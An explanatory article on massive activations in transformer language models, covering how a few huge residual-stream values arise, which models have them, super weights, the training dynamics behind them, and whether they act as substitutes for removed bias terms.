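# Massive activations in transformer language models and whether they take the place of bias terms

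## What does a bias term do, and why did language models drop it?

Massive activations are a few very large numbers inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. They reach about a thousand times the typical value or more, appear in only a handful of places, and barely change when the text changes. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them and described them as "indispensable bias terms". An ordinary bias term is a constant that a network learns in training, stores alongside its weights and adds regardless of the input. Many recent language models have few or none, which suggests that training may have put back, in another form, the biases that designers took out. Testing this takes some care, because a transformer has several places for a bias and a bias does a different job in each.

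### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small, 2,880 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a feed-forward block (usually called an MLP). Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later blocks read what earlier blocks wrote. Because the stream is a plain sum, anything one block adds stays there until another block adds its negative.

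In most current models a block does not read the residual stream raw. A normalisation step rescales the vector h first. Older models use LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d numbers in h, g is a learned scale for each coordinate, β is a learned shift for each coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which subtracts no mean and has no shift:

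RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

If every scale is 1 and every shift is 0, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 3) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (0.45, 1.34). Both divide by a size computed from the whole vector, so when one coordinate grows, the others come out smaller.

Attention moves information between tokens. It runs in parallel units called heads. For each token i, a head multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_head measures how well token j's key matches token i's query, where d_head is the length of those vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

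Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Both sums run over the tokens up to and including i. The weights are positive and add up to one, even when none of those tokens contains useful information.

The MLP works on each token separately. In the older design, with x for the normalised vector, it computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each row w of W_in, with its entry b from b_in, makes one hidden unit. The unit computes a pre-activation z = w·x + b and passes it through GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A z well above zero goes through almost unchanged, and a z well below zero comes out near zero. The unit therefore works as a soft switch, an MLP gate. The newer SwiGLU design gives the switching and the content separate matrices:

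MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

In its usual form there is no b anywhere in that line.

### A bias is a weight on something that never changes

In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the vector b is an explicit bias. In an MLP gate, it sets a threshold. If b = −1.5, a token's content must contribute more than 1.5 to make the gate's pre-activation z positive. A contribution of 2.0 gives z = 0.5, and GELU outputs about 0.35, compared with 1.95 without the bias.

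Without b, the gate can behave exactly as before if one coordinate of x equals 10 for every token, because a weight of −0.15 on that coordinate always contributes −1.5. Elhage and colleagues leave biases out of their mathematics because one can fold them into the weights by "creating a dimension that is always one".

The coordinate is equivalent to a stored b only while its value stays constant. If it varies between 9 and 11, the threshold varies between 1.35 and 1.65, and if a researcher sets it to zero, the threshold disappears. Neither change would affect a stored b. The coordinate must also equal 10 after normalisation, because the gate receives the normalised vector. A fixed value in the residual stream is therefore not enough if the size of the rest of the vector varies. An offset like this, which the model computes in its activations instead of storing as a parameter, is an implicit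 bias. A constant component along any direction can also provide one.

A gate's operating point is the value at which its pre-activation sits on typical input, and so how much extra input it needs to switch on. Because z is linear in x, its average over ordinary text splits exactly in two:

average z = w·r + b

where r is the average of the normalised vectors. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, uses this split to measure how much of the operating point comes from each term. In the example above, if the content averages out to zero, the operating point is −1.5 in both versions. In one version all of it comes from b, and in the other all of it comes from w·r. Watching the gate on ordinary text would never tell them apart. One has to inspect the weights or disturb the input.

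### Where a bias can sit

The most obvious bias terms are those in linear layers. A bias in an MLP's input layer sets the thresholds at which its hidden units activate. A bias in the output layer of an MLP or attention block adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token.

The LayerNorm shift β also acts as a bias, though it is easier to overlook than b. It is added to the vector just before the block's weights are applied. Since W(x + β) = Wx + Wβ, every gate in the block gets a constant offset of w·β, even if the gate has no b of its own. Removing all explicit biases from a model's gates therefore means removing both b and β.

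Biases on queries, keys and values have different effects. A value bias b_v adds the same constant to the head's output for every token, because the attention weights sum to one: Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(vⱼ + b_v) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ + b_v. A query bias gives the head a fixed preference by raising the scores of some keys and lowering others, regardless of which token is attending. A key bias b_k adds qᵢ·b_k to every score in token i's row, which has no effect because a softmax doesn't change when the same number is added to every score. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, points to a proof of this redundancy and to experiments in which attention biases made little difference. The cancellation is exact only when the key bias is the same at every position. Rotary position embeddings, now the common way to encode word order, rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position after the layer has added the bias,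 so the key bias still has some effect in those models.

The last place is inside the softmax itself. Sun and colleagues tried giving each head one extra learned key k′ and value v′, as though an additional token stood in every text. If token i puts weight A′ᵢ on the extra slot, the head's output becomes

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ + A′ᵢ v′

The vector v′ is fixed but its share of the attention depends on the query, so this key-value bias adds the same vector in varying amounts. GPT-OSS has a reduced version. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which lets the head give no weight to any token. This bias has no v′ to go with it, so it can reduce the head's output but adds nothing to it. As *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out, the head therefore cannot use it to encode bias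 information.

### Which models have which

| Model | MLP biases | Query, key and value biases | Normalisation shift | Extra term in the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OPT | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pythia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Phi-2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5 | no | yes | no | no |
| LLaMA | no | no | no | no |
| Mistral | no | no | no | no |
| GPT-OSS | yes | yes | no | yes, without a value |

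The first four rows follow the older pattern, with LayerNorm and biases throughout. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) lists biases in both the normalisation and feed-forward layers of OPT, a 2022 model family from Meta. Pythia, a model family used to study training, follows the GPT-NeoX design. Penzai, a software library that rebuilds open models from common parts, implements that design in its *gpt_neox* module with biases for all weight matrices. Penzai's *llamalike_common* module, which covers LLaMA and Mistral, has no biases for weight matrices or normalisation layers.

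The other two models in the table do have some biases. Tuomi calls Qwen2.5 bias-free, which is true of its gates, normalisation and output projections but not of its query, key and value projections. This makes it a clean test case for gates but a poor one for attention. GPT-OSS, from 2025, goes against the trend of dropping biases. Hugging Face's *GptOss* documentation shows biases switched on by default in the query, key, value and output projections, and the model code in vLLM's *gpt oss* page handles further biases for the MLPs. Raschka remarked on not having seen attention biases since the GPT-2 days. The table shows that they were not that rare, but they had become unusual.

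### Why designers removed them

The original 2017 transformer had biases in both linear layers of its MLP. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which introduced SwiGLU, left them out. Its only serious explanation is "Following the T5 codebase, we use a version with no bias", where T5 is an earlier Google model. The paper's experiments don't test the effect of removing biases, because the plain ReLU baseline had none either. SwiGLU beat that baseline on held-out text, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better).

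Google dropped biases from the weight matrices and normalisation layers of PaLM, its large model of 2022, and reported that this made training more stable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as the standard reason for removing them. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the model excludes all bias terms "in order to improve training stability", following LLaMA and PaLM, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) keeps the rule for the next generation. However, *LLaMA* (2023) does not mention biases when it lists the model's main differences from the original transformer, which are normalising each block's input, SwiGLU and rotary embeddings.

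Language models dropped the normalisation shift mostly for another reason, efficiency. They replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which leaves out both the shift and the mean subtraction. RMSNorm makes one pass over the vector where LayerNorm needs two, and Raschka explains that this reduces communication on the graphics chips that run the model.

So the case for removing bias terms rests on a good deal of precedent, normalisation that takes less computation, and a report of smoother training. Smoother training doesn't show whether the finished model still needs constants and gets them some other way. Tuomi suggests that gates lose little without b because their thresholds hardly depended on it in most of the models tested, but attention could easily be different.

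Whether massive activations replace bias terms is therefore best asked separately for attention, the MLP and normalisation. In attention, a massive activation might lead heads to add a fixed vector to their output, as a value bias or a key-value bias would. In the MLP, it might hold gates below their switching point, as b_in would. This is harder to argue, because each gate's input comes from a single token, and most tokens carry no massive activation. In normalisation, a huge coordinate increases the divisor and so shrinks every other coordinate in that token's vector. This would act as a gain control, which multiplies those coordinates by a factor, so no b in Wx + b could replace it, even if the factor were constant.

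## What are massive activations, and where do they appear?

An activation here is a single number in the residual stream, the value of one dimension of one token's vector after one layer. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and dimensions at that layer. They describe this definition as loose, but the exact cutoffs rarely matter. In LLaMA2-13B, for example, the two largest magnitudes on a short test input are 1,264 and 781, and the third is 51.

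| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median | Massive dimensions | Spike tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token, first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some short words |

A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer in LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. LLaMA2-70B has values above 15,000.

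The values also vary little from text to text. Over 100 passages, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the spread was about 1%. By contrast, an activation at the top 1% of magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so even its sign depends on the text.

Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the affected dimensions spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. In the table's LLaMA2-7B numbers, the ratios 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477 are both about 1.7, as one would expect if each pair belongs to one token.

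### A sudden rise and a late fall

Massive activations are absent at the start of the network and gone, or nearly gone, by the end. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they appear in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B they start at layer 4, and in LLaMA2-70B at layer 9.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced this curve to individual blocks. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, the values persist through the following blocks, which add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same dimensions. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, for example, block 14 of 72 adds the spike, and blocks 70 and 72 remove it.

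Some models depart from this pattern. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and noted that in Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers. Tuomi reports that Phi-2's first-token spike emerges as late as layer 21 of 32 and peaks at about 1,250. In several of Google's open Gemma models, the values keep climbing through the network instead of levelling off.

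### Which tokens carry them

Sun and colleagues sort models into three classes:

- **First token only:** LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- **First token and the first period or line break:** LLaMA2-7B and its chat version. If the text contains neither a period nor a line break, two massive activations remain instead of four.
- **First token, delimiters and some words with little meaning of their own:** LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2. The words include "and", "from" and "of", and in LLaMA2-70B also some digits in dates.

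Chat training mostly doesn't change where massive activations appear, although in Mixtral they no longer occur on line breaks. They aren't always on words with little meaning, since Owen and colleagues found them on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in two Gemma 3 models and Falcon-7B.

Almost any token becomes a spike token in the first position, whatever its meaning. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary there, in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% (Qwen2.5) and 99.93% (Qwen3) of them spiked. In Llama 3 8B, only 300 of 128,256 tokens did not. Most of the tokens that did not spike there are rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. At later positions, the tokens that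 had spiked in the first position rarely did so.

Many models are designed to read every text with a special beginning-of-sequence token in front. Adding this token doesn't change the positions or dimensions of the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B, but in Mixtral some of them shift onto it. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the token was present. The lack of massive activations without the token is weak evidence that Gemma can do without them, because these models predict text badly when the token is missing. Gemma-7B's perplexity on WikiText (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rises from 6.4 to about 300 million.

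### How researchers came across them

Researchers had described parts of this phenomenon before 2024, under other names. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, an early Google language model, for normalisation parameters far from the average. In BERT-base they found them in two dimensions, 308 and 381. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions. Zeroing the 48 normalisation parameters behind these two dimensions raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 parameters from randomly chosen dimensions raised it only to 2.31. GPT-2 showed a similar effect.

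Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). The rogue dimensions responded most strongly to the first position and to the period, which in hindsight looks like an early observation of spike tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens that both came first in their texts had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

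Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing one rogue dimension at a time in one of the last four layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions throughout the model, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that outliers interfered with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for instance as whole numbers from −127 to 127 with a scale set by the largest value. If the largest value is 2,622, neighbouring steps are about 20 apart, and a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero. The outliers they found were much smaller than 2,622 but far more common than activations of that size. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions.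 In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, one text of about 2,000 tokens produced some 150,000 such values, all in six dimensions.

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which studied very long inputs. A model that keeps only the most recent tokens in memory performs poorly on such inputs, but it recovers if it also keeps the first few tokens, which receive heavy attention whatever their meaning. The researchers also trained a small model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and this model needed to keep only that token along with the recent ones.

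### Four things that are easy to confuse

The residual stream at one layer is a grid of numbers, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension.

| Object | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | one enormous cell | a value of about 2,600 at the first token of LLaMA2-7B |
| Outlier dimension | a column that is large for most tokens | dimension 308 in BERT-base |
| Attention sink | a token that receives much of the attention | the first token in most models |
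| Reference direction | the average row over ordinary text, after normalisation | Tuomi's average in Phi-2 |

**Massive activations and outlier dimensions.** Sun and colleagues applied a slightly stricter version of the *LLM.int8()* definition of outlier dimensions to LLaMA2. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them was a massive dimension. This is partly because the definition requires a dimension to be large for at least 6% of tokens. One or two spike tokens in a text of 4,096 are far fewer than that, so a massive dimension can qualify only if it is also large for many ordinary tokens.

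In some models, unlike in LLaMA2, massive dimensions are also large for ordinary tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba. Its first token has values above 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423, and dimension 1423 is also large for most other tokens. Dimension 1423 is therefore both a massive dimension and an outlier dimension, which the paper calls a "residual sink". Outlier dimensions also occur without massive activations, as in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next.

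Massive activations and attention sinks usually involve the same tokens, but a massive activation is a value in the residual stream, while an attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights. A model can evidently form attention sinks without massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied where normalisation takes place. One arrangement cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46% to 42%.

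**Massive activations and the reference direction.** Tuomi leaves the first 16 positions out of the average used to compute the reference direction, so the first token's spike cannot enter it directly. In Phi-2, the reference direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.17 with the first token's direction, and at most 0.27 with the massive dimensions. Tuomi warns that this separation may not hold in other models. In some SwiGLU models, the largest coordinates of the reference direction are the massive dimensions.

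### Which models have them

Seventeen of the 18 models that Owen and colleagues tested have massive activations, at least when the text starts with the special token. These models include GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2, Phi-4, two Falcon models, three Llama models, Mistral-7B, the first OLMo and every Gemma model in the sample. In Gemma 3 the values exceed the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can store (about 65,500) and turn into infinities. Other recent open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, also have massive activations.

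OLMo-2-7B was the only model in the sample that showed no massive activations either with or without the special token. A plausible reason is that OLMo 2 normalises the output of each block, along with the queries and keys, but not the block's input. In the experiment by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, a similar arrangement brought the peak down to 92. Normalising both the input and the output of each block, as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do, brought it down only to 520.

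Whether a model has explicit biases does not determine whether it has massive activations. GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2 have biases throughout and still form massive activations. GPT-2 appears to form them without biases too. Owen and colleagues retrained the 124-million-parameter version with settings that list biases as "not used", and massive activations appeared in layer 2. OLMo and OLMo 2 both leave out all bias terms, but only OLMo has massive activations.

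GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2 have massive activations even though their linear layers include bias terms. This is evidence against the simplest replacement hypothesis, that massive activations appeared because designers removed b from Wx + b. They could still stand in for a kind of bias these models lack, such as a key-value bias inside the softmax.

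## How does a model produce them, and why does training lead there?

Researchers understand fairly well how a trained model produces massive activations, at least in the Llama and Qwen families, but they are less sure why training leads to them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues give the most detailed account of the mechanism, mainly for LLaMA2-7B. Their account starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself.

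### From the first token to the spike

With only one token to attend to, the softmax has a single score, and its weight is always 1. Each head therefore outputs the first token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

attention(x) = W_VO x

Here x is the token's normalised vector, and W_VO combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. The result depends on the surrounding text for later tokens, but the same matrix applies to the first token in every text. Over the early layers, it turns the first token's vector towards one direction, the trigger direction s.

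The first token's spike therefore cannot depend on the rest of the text. If a model starts every text with the same special token, the spike is the same number every time. This constancy is part of the case for calling massive activations biases, but the value at the first position would be constant even if no later layer used it.

Periods and line breaks become spike tokens in a slightly different way. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned scales of the early RMSNorm steps, so they come out of normalisation unusually large. In many heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself. This leaves it almost as isolated as a first token, and the same matrices turn it towards s.

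One early MLP then does the amplifying. For spike tokens, SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged, so the switch effectively drops out of the SwiGLU formula. What remains is a product of two linear functions, and the amount added to dimension k is

MLP(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ W_down[k, i] · (pᵢ·x) · (uᵢ·x) = xᵀ Sₖ x

where pᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and Sₖ is a symmetric matrix built from these weights. This is a quadratic form, so doubling x would quadruple the output. For a massive dimension, one eigenvalue λₖ of Sₖ is far larger than all the others, and its eigenvector is the trigger direction. The expression then simplifies to

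MLP(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

where θ is the angle between x and s. The factor d appears because RMSNorm gives x a length of √d, once one folds its learned scales into the weights. In LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096. If λₖ were 1, a token with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to s would receive about 2,600. A token with a similarity of 0.02, which is typical of unrelated directions, would receive less than 2.

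The massive dimensions spike together because they share nearly the same s, and their eigenvalues set the ratios between their values. Quadratic forms of this size occur only in the blocks that create or cancel the spike. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels the spike, and SiLU is again almost inactive there. In LLaMA2-13B and some Qwen models, an attention block near the end helps cancel it.

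Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace the spike to one early layer in each of ten models from five families. The layers they identify mostly match those found by Shangwen Sun and colleagues. For example, both teams identify layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, though Sun's team finds that layer 5 also contributes in the latter. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for inputs of 10 tokens and of more than 1,000.

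When Shi and colleagues removed the normalisation step before this layer's MLP, the spike was much smaller but still there. When they removed the MLP itself, large values still appeared at the first token in the middle layers and then faded. This layer is therefore the main source of the spike but probably not the only one. The gradual build-up in Phi-2 and OPT fits the single-layer account less well.

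### A handful of weights

Much of the size of λₖ comes from a few unusually large entries of W_down. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already identified these entries, which it calls super weights, from spikes in the matrix's inputs and outputs. The super weight connects a hidden unit in layer 2 to dimension 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, and a hidden unit in layer 4 to dimension 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. Both dimensions have massive activations. Most of the models had no more than three super weights, and chat training did not change their positions.

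Yu and colleagues tested the super weight of the original Llama-7B by setting it to zero:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 5.7 |
| super weight set to zero | 35% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69% | 6.1 |
| super weight set to zero, spike restored | 50% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight. Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, but restoring the activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. More than half of the loss must have had another cause, possibly the effect on ordinary tokens, since the weight feeds the same dimension for every token. The total loss therefore overstates how much the model depends on the massive activation itself.

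Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, looked one step earlier, at the rows of W_gate and W_up that feed the largest hidden units. In Llama-3-8B, the rows for the top five units contain about 41,000 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. Setting them to zero raised the average perplexity on three text collections from 8.2 to 122.7. Setting all the other rows in the two matrices to zero instead raised it to only 21.0. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same two changes raised perplexity from 3.6 to 1,135 and 5.8, respectively. Apparently the model can work without most of what this MLP computes, apart from the spike.

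The same concentration appears in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a few experts produce the extreme values, and that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its output repetitive and uninformative.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test with the coordinates Yu and colleagues had published. All five models collapsed. OLMo-7B's perplexity, for instance, rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the collapse is not universal. That conclusion seems too strong, because a large weight produces a spike only if a large hidden activation reaches it. A search by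 weight size could easily have missed the super weights in those models.

### What changes the size of the spike

Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran their normalisation experiments as part of a larger study of which design choices matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter baseline model on 100 billion tokens of web text, then repeated the training with one change at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation |
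|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| no weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| half the learning rate | 10.7 | 2,251 |
| twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| a single linear layer instead of each MLP | 12.5 | 688 |
| more attention instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 637 |

The last three rows show that the quadratic amplifier produces massive activations efficiently but isn't necessary for them. GELU also produces the spike in one step, while the linear and attention-only models build it up over several layers and end with much smaller values. Some changes to attention or normalisation reduce the spikes even further.

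Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Without it, the spike more than tripled and perplexity got slightly worse. The best model in the table, trained on twice as much text, had a spike less than half the baseline size. The weak link between spike size and perplexity suggests that the exact size matters little to the finished model. This is probably because of normalisation, since once the spike dominates a token's vector, tripling it barely changes what the next block receives.

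### Birth, growth and consolidation

Massive activations are absent at the start of training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed them through the saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. For each layer they took the ratio of the largest activation to the median and fitted

ratio(t) = A · e^(−κx) · log x + K, with x = τt + t₀

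where t is the training step and the other five letters are constants fitted to each curve. The logarithm makes the curve rise quickly at first, and the exponential can pull it down later. Pythia's training ended at step 143,000. By then the ratio had generally peaked and begun to fall in the shallow and deep layers, but it was still rising in the middle layers. The formula fits very well, with an average R² of 0.984 over 188 layers, though it describes the curve without explaining it.

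The ratio of a massive activation to the median can rise even while the massive activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) saw this in a 51-million-parameter model in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. They therefore measured the magnitudes directly, both in small models they trained without bias terms and in Pythia.

Chance largely determines which dimensions become massive. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no top-three dimension in common. In the most closely tracked run, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000. Their share of the spike token's squared length then grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training, as activations in most of the other large dimensions shrank. A dimension index such as 2533 in LLaMA2-7B therefore has no meaning outside that model.

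Weight decay limits the growth of massive activations and helps set when it stops, although the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in the paper's subtitle seems to suggest otherwise. This agrees with the 7B experiment, where spikes grew more without weight decay. McClendon and colleagues took the 51-million-parameter model near its peak and continued training with and without weight decay. With decay, the massive activation levelled off and the typical activation fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate, whereas the typical activation kept growing without decay. Across decay strengths λ from 0.05 to 0.4, the massive activation's peak was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so four times as much decay halved the peak.

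This rule gives infinity at λ = 0, so it cannot predict the 7B model's value of 12,275. Without weight decay, the small model showed no peak, and the final size depended on when training ended. The spike was smaller after twice as much training text, which would fit a rise followed by a decline, but a longer run also changes the learning-rate schedule.

The growth seems to depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Nearly all language models use Adam, or AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so a tiny but steady gradient can produce a large step. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients pushed the relevant weights to grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeded the decay.

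McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large dimensions survive and others fade. It is also unclear why the massive activation eventually shrinks, since at the usual decay strength the weights that produce it kept growing while it declined.

### Is the optimiser to blame?

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) names Adam as the main cause of outlier activations. Adam scales each weight's update separately, which favors the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't favor them because it uses the same step size for every weight.

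Two GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can attend to nothing. The largest activation was 432 in the model trained with Adam and only 18 in the model trained with SGD with momentum. The SGD model trained for eight times as many steps and reached a lower perplexity (25.3 against 26.6), so a model with softmax-1 can predict text well without massive activations. The comparison doesn't show that a model with ordinary attention would do equally well without them.

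SGD is too slow for training large models, so Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, which amounts to a rotation, then applies Adam and rotates the result back:

update = Qᵀ · Adam(Q · gradient)

Adam's rescaling then no longer favours individual weights. The team trained models with OrthoAdam, with softmax-1 and with both. The table gives the largest activation, averaged over layers, in models with 130 million parameters.

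| Model and tokens | Standard | softmax-1 only | OrthoAdam only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first token | 7,018 | 1,134 | 4,285 | 318 |
| GPT-2, other tokens | 1,015 | 968 | 433 | 262 |
| Llama 2, first token | 4,623 | 1,340 | 4,686 | 161 |
| Llama 2, other tokens | 1,627 | 1,230 | 1,629 | 157 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam mostly reduces the outliers on ordinary tokens, and softmax-1 mostly reduces the first-token spike. This suggests that outlier dimensions and massive activations have partly different causes. In the Llama 2 model, though, OrthoAdam has no effect by itself. With both changes, some values still exceed 100, but they are no longer much larger than the rest of the vector. Perplexity hardly changes in any of these models.

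Even the two changes together are not always enough. All the models in the table use an RMSNorm with one learned scale for the whole vector. When Kaul and colleagues restored a separate scale for each dimension, as in Llama models, the largest activation rose from 44 to 737. Adam is therefore one contributing cause, along with a softmax that forces heads to attend to something and normalisation that scales each dimension separately. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) likewise found that replacing either Adam or softmax attention removed the spikes, though the attention sinks remained when SGD replaced Adam.

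Kaul and colleagues also directly tested the simplest replacement hypothesis, that massive activations make up for missing biases in linear layers. They trained a small GPT-2 with Adam and ordinary softmax, once with those biases and once without. The largest activation was 1,676 with biases and 1,104 without them, at the same perplexity. Under the hypothesis, removing the biases should have made the activations larger. This is only one small model, but the result agrees with the earlier evidence from GPT-2, OPT and Phi-2.

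### Why would training favour a large value?

Adam can keep weights growing even when their gradients are weak, but those gradients must still point towards a larger spike. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that the spike protects the first token from very large gradients. Training sends an error signal backwards through the attention weights. When hundreds of later tokens attend to the first one, their signals add up there, mainly through its value vector.

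Normalisation can reduce this pile-up. Because it divides the vector h by its root-mean-square size, rms(h), its derivative contains the same division:

‖gradient at h‖ ≤ max|g| · ‖gradient at x‖ / rms(h)

where x is the normalised vector and g holds the learned scales. A token with a vector 100 times larger thus has a limit 100 times lower on the gradient that passes back through the normalisation step. As a test, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that flow through the value vectors. The massive activations shrank, and the attention sinks remained.

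McClendon and colleagues checked the formula by zeroing large dimensions one at a time in their small model. The gradient times rms(h) stayed almost constant, as predicted. But removing the massive activation changed rms(h) by only about 5%, so the damping came from the combined size of many dimensions. Large, fully trained models may differ, since a few dimensions make up almost all of the vector's length in those models.

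*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding gates to attention in Pythia-410M reduces the sinks, the gradient pile-up and the massive activations. The gradient explanation predicts this, but because all three fall together, the result doesn't show which of them causes the others.

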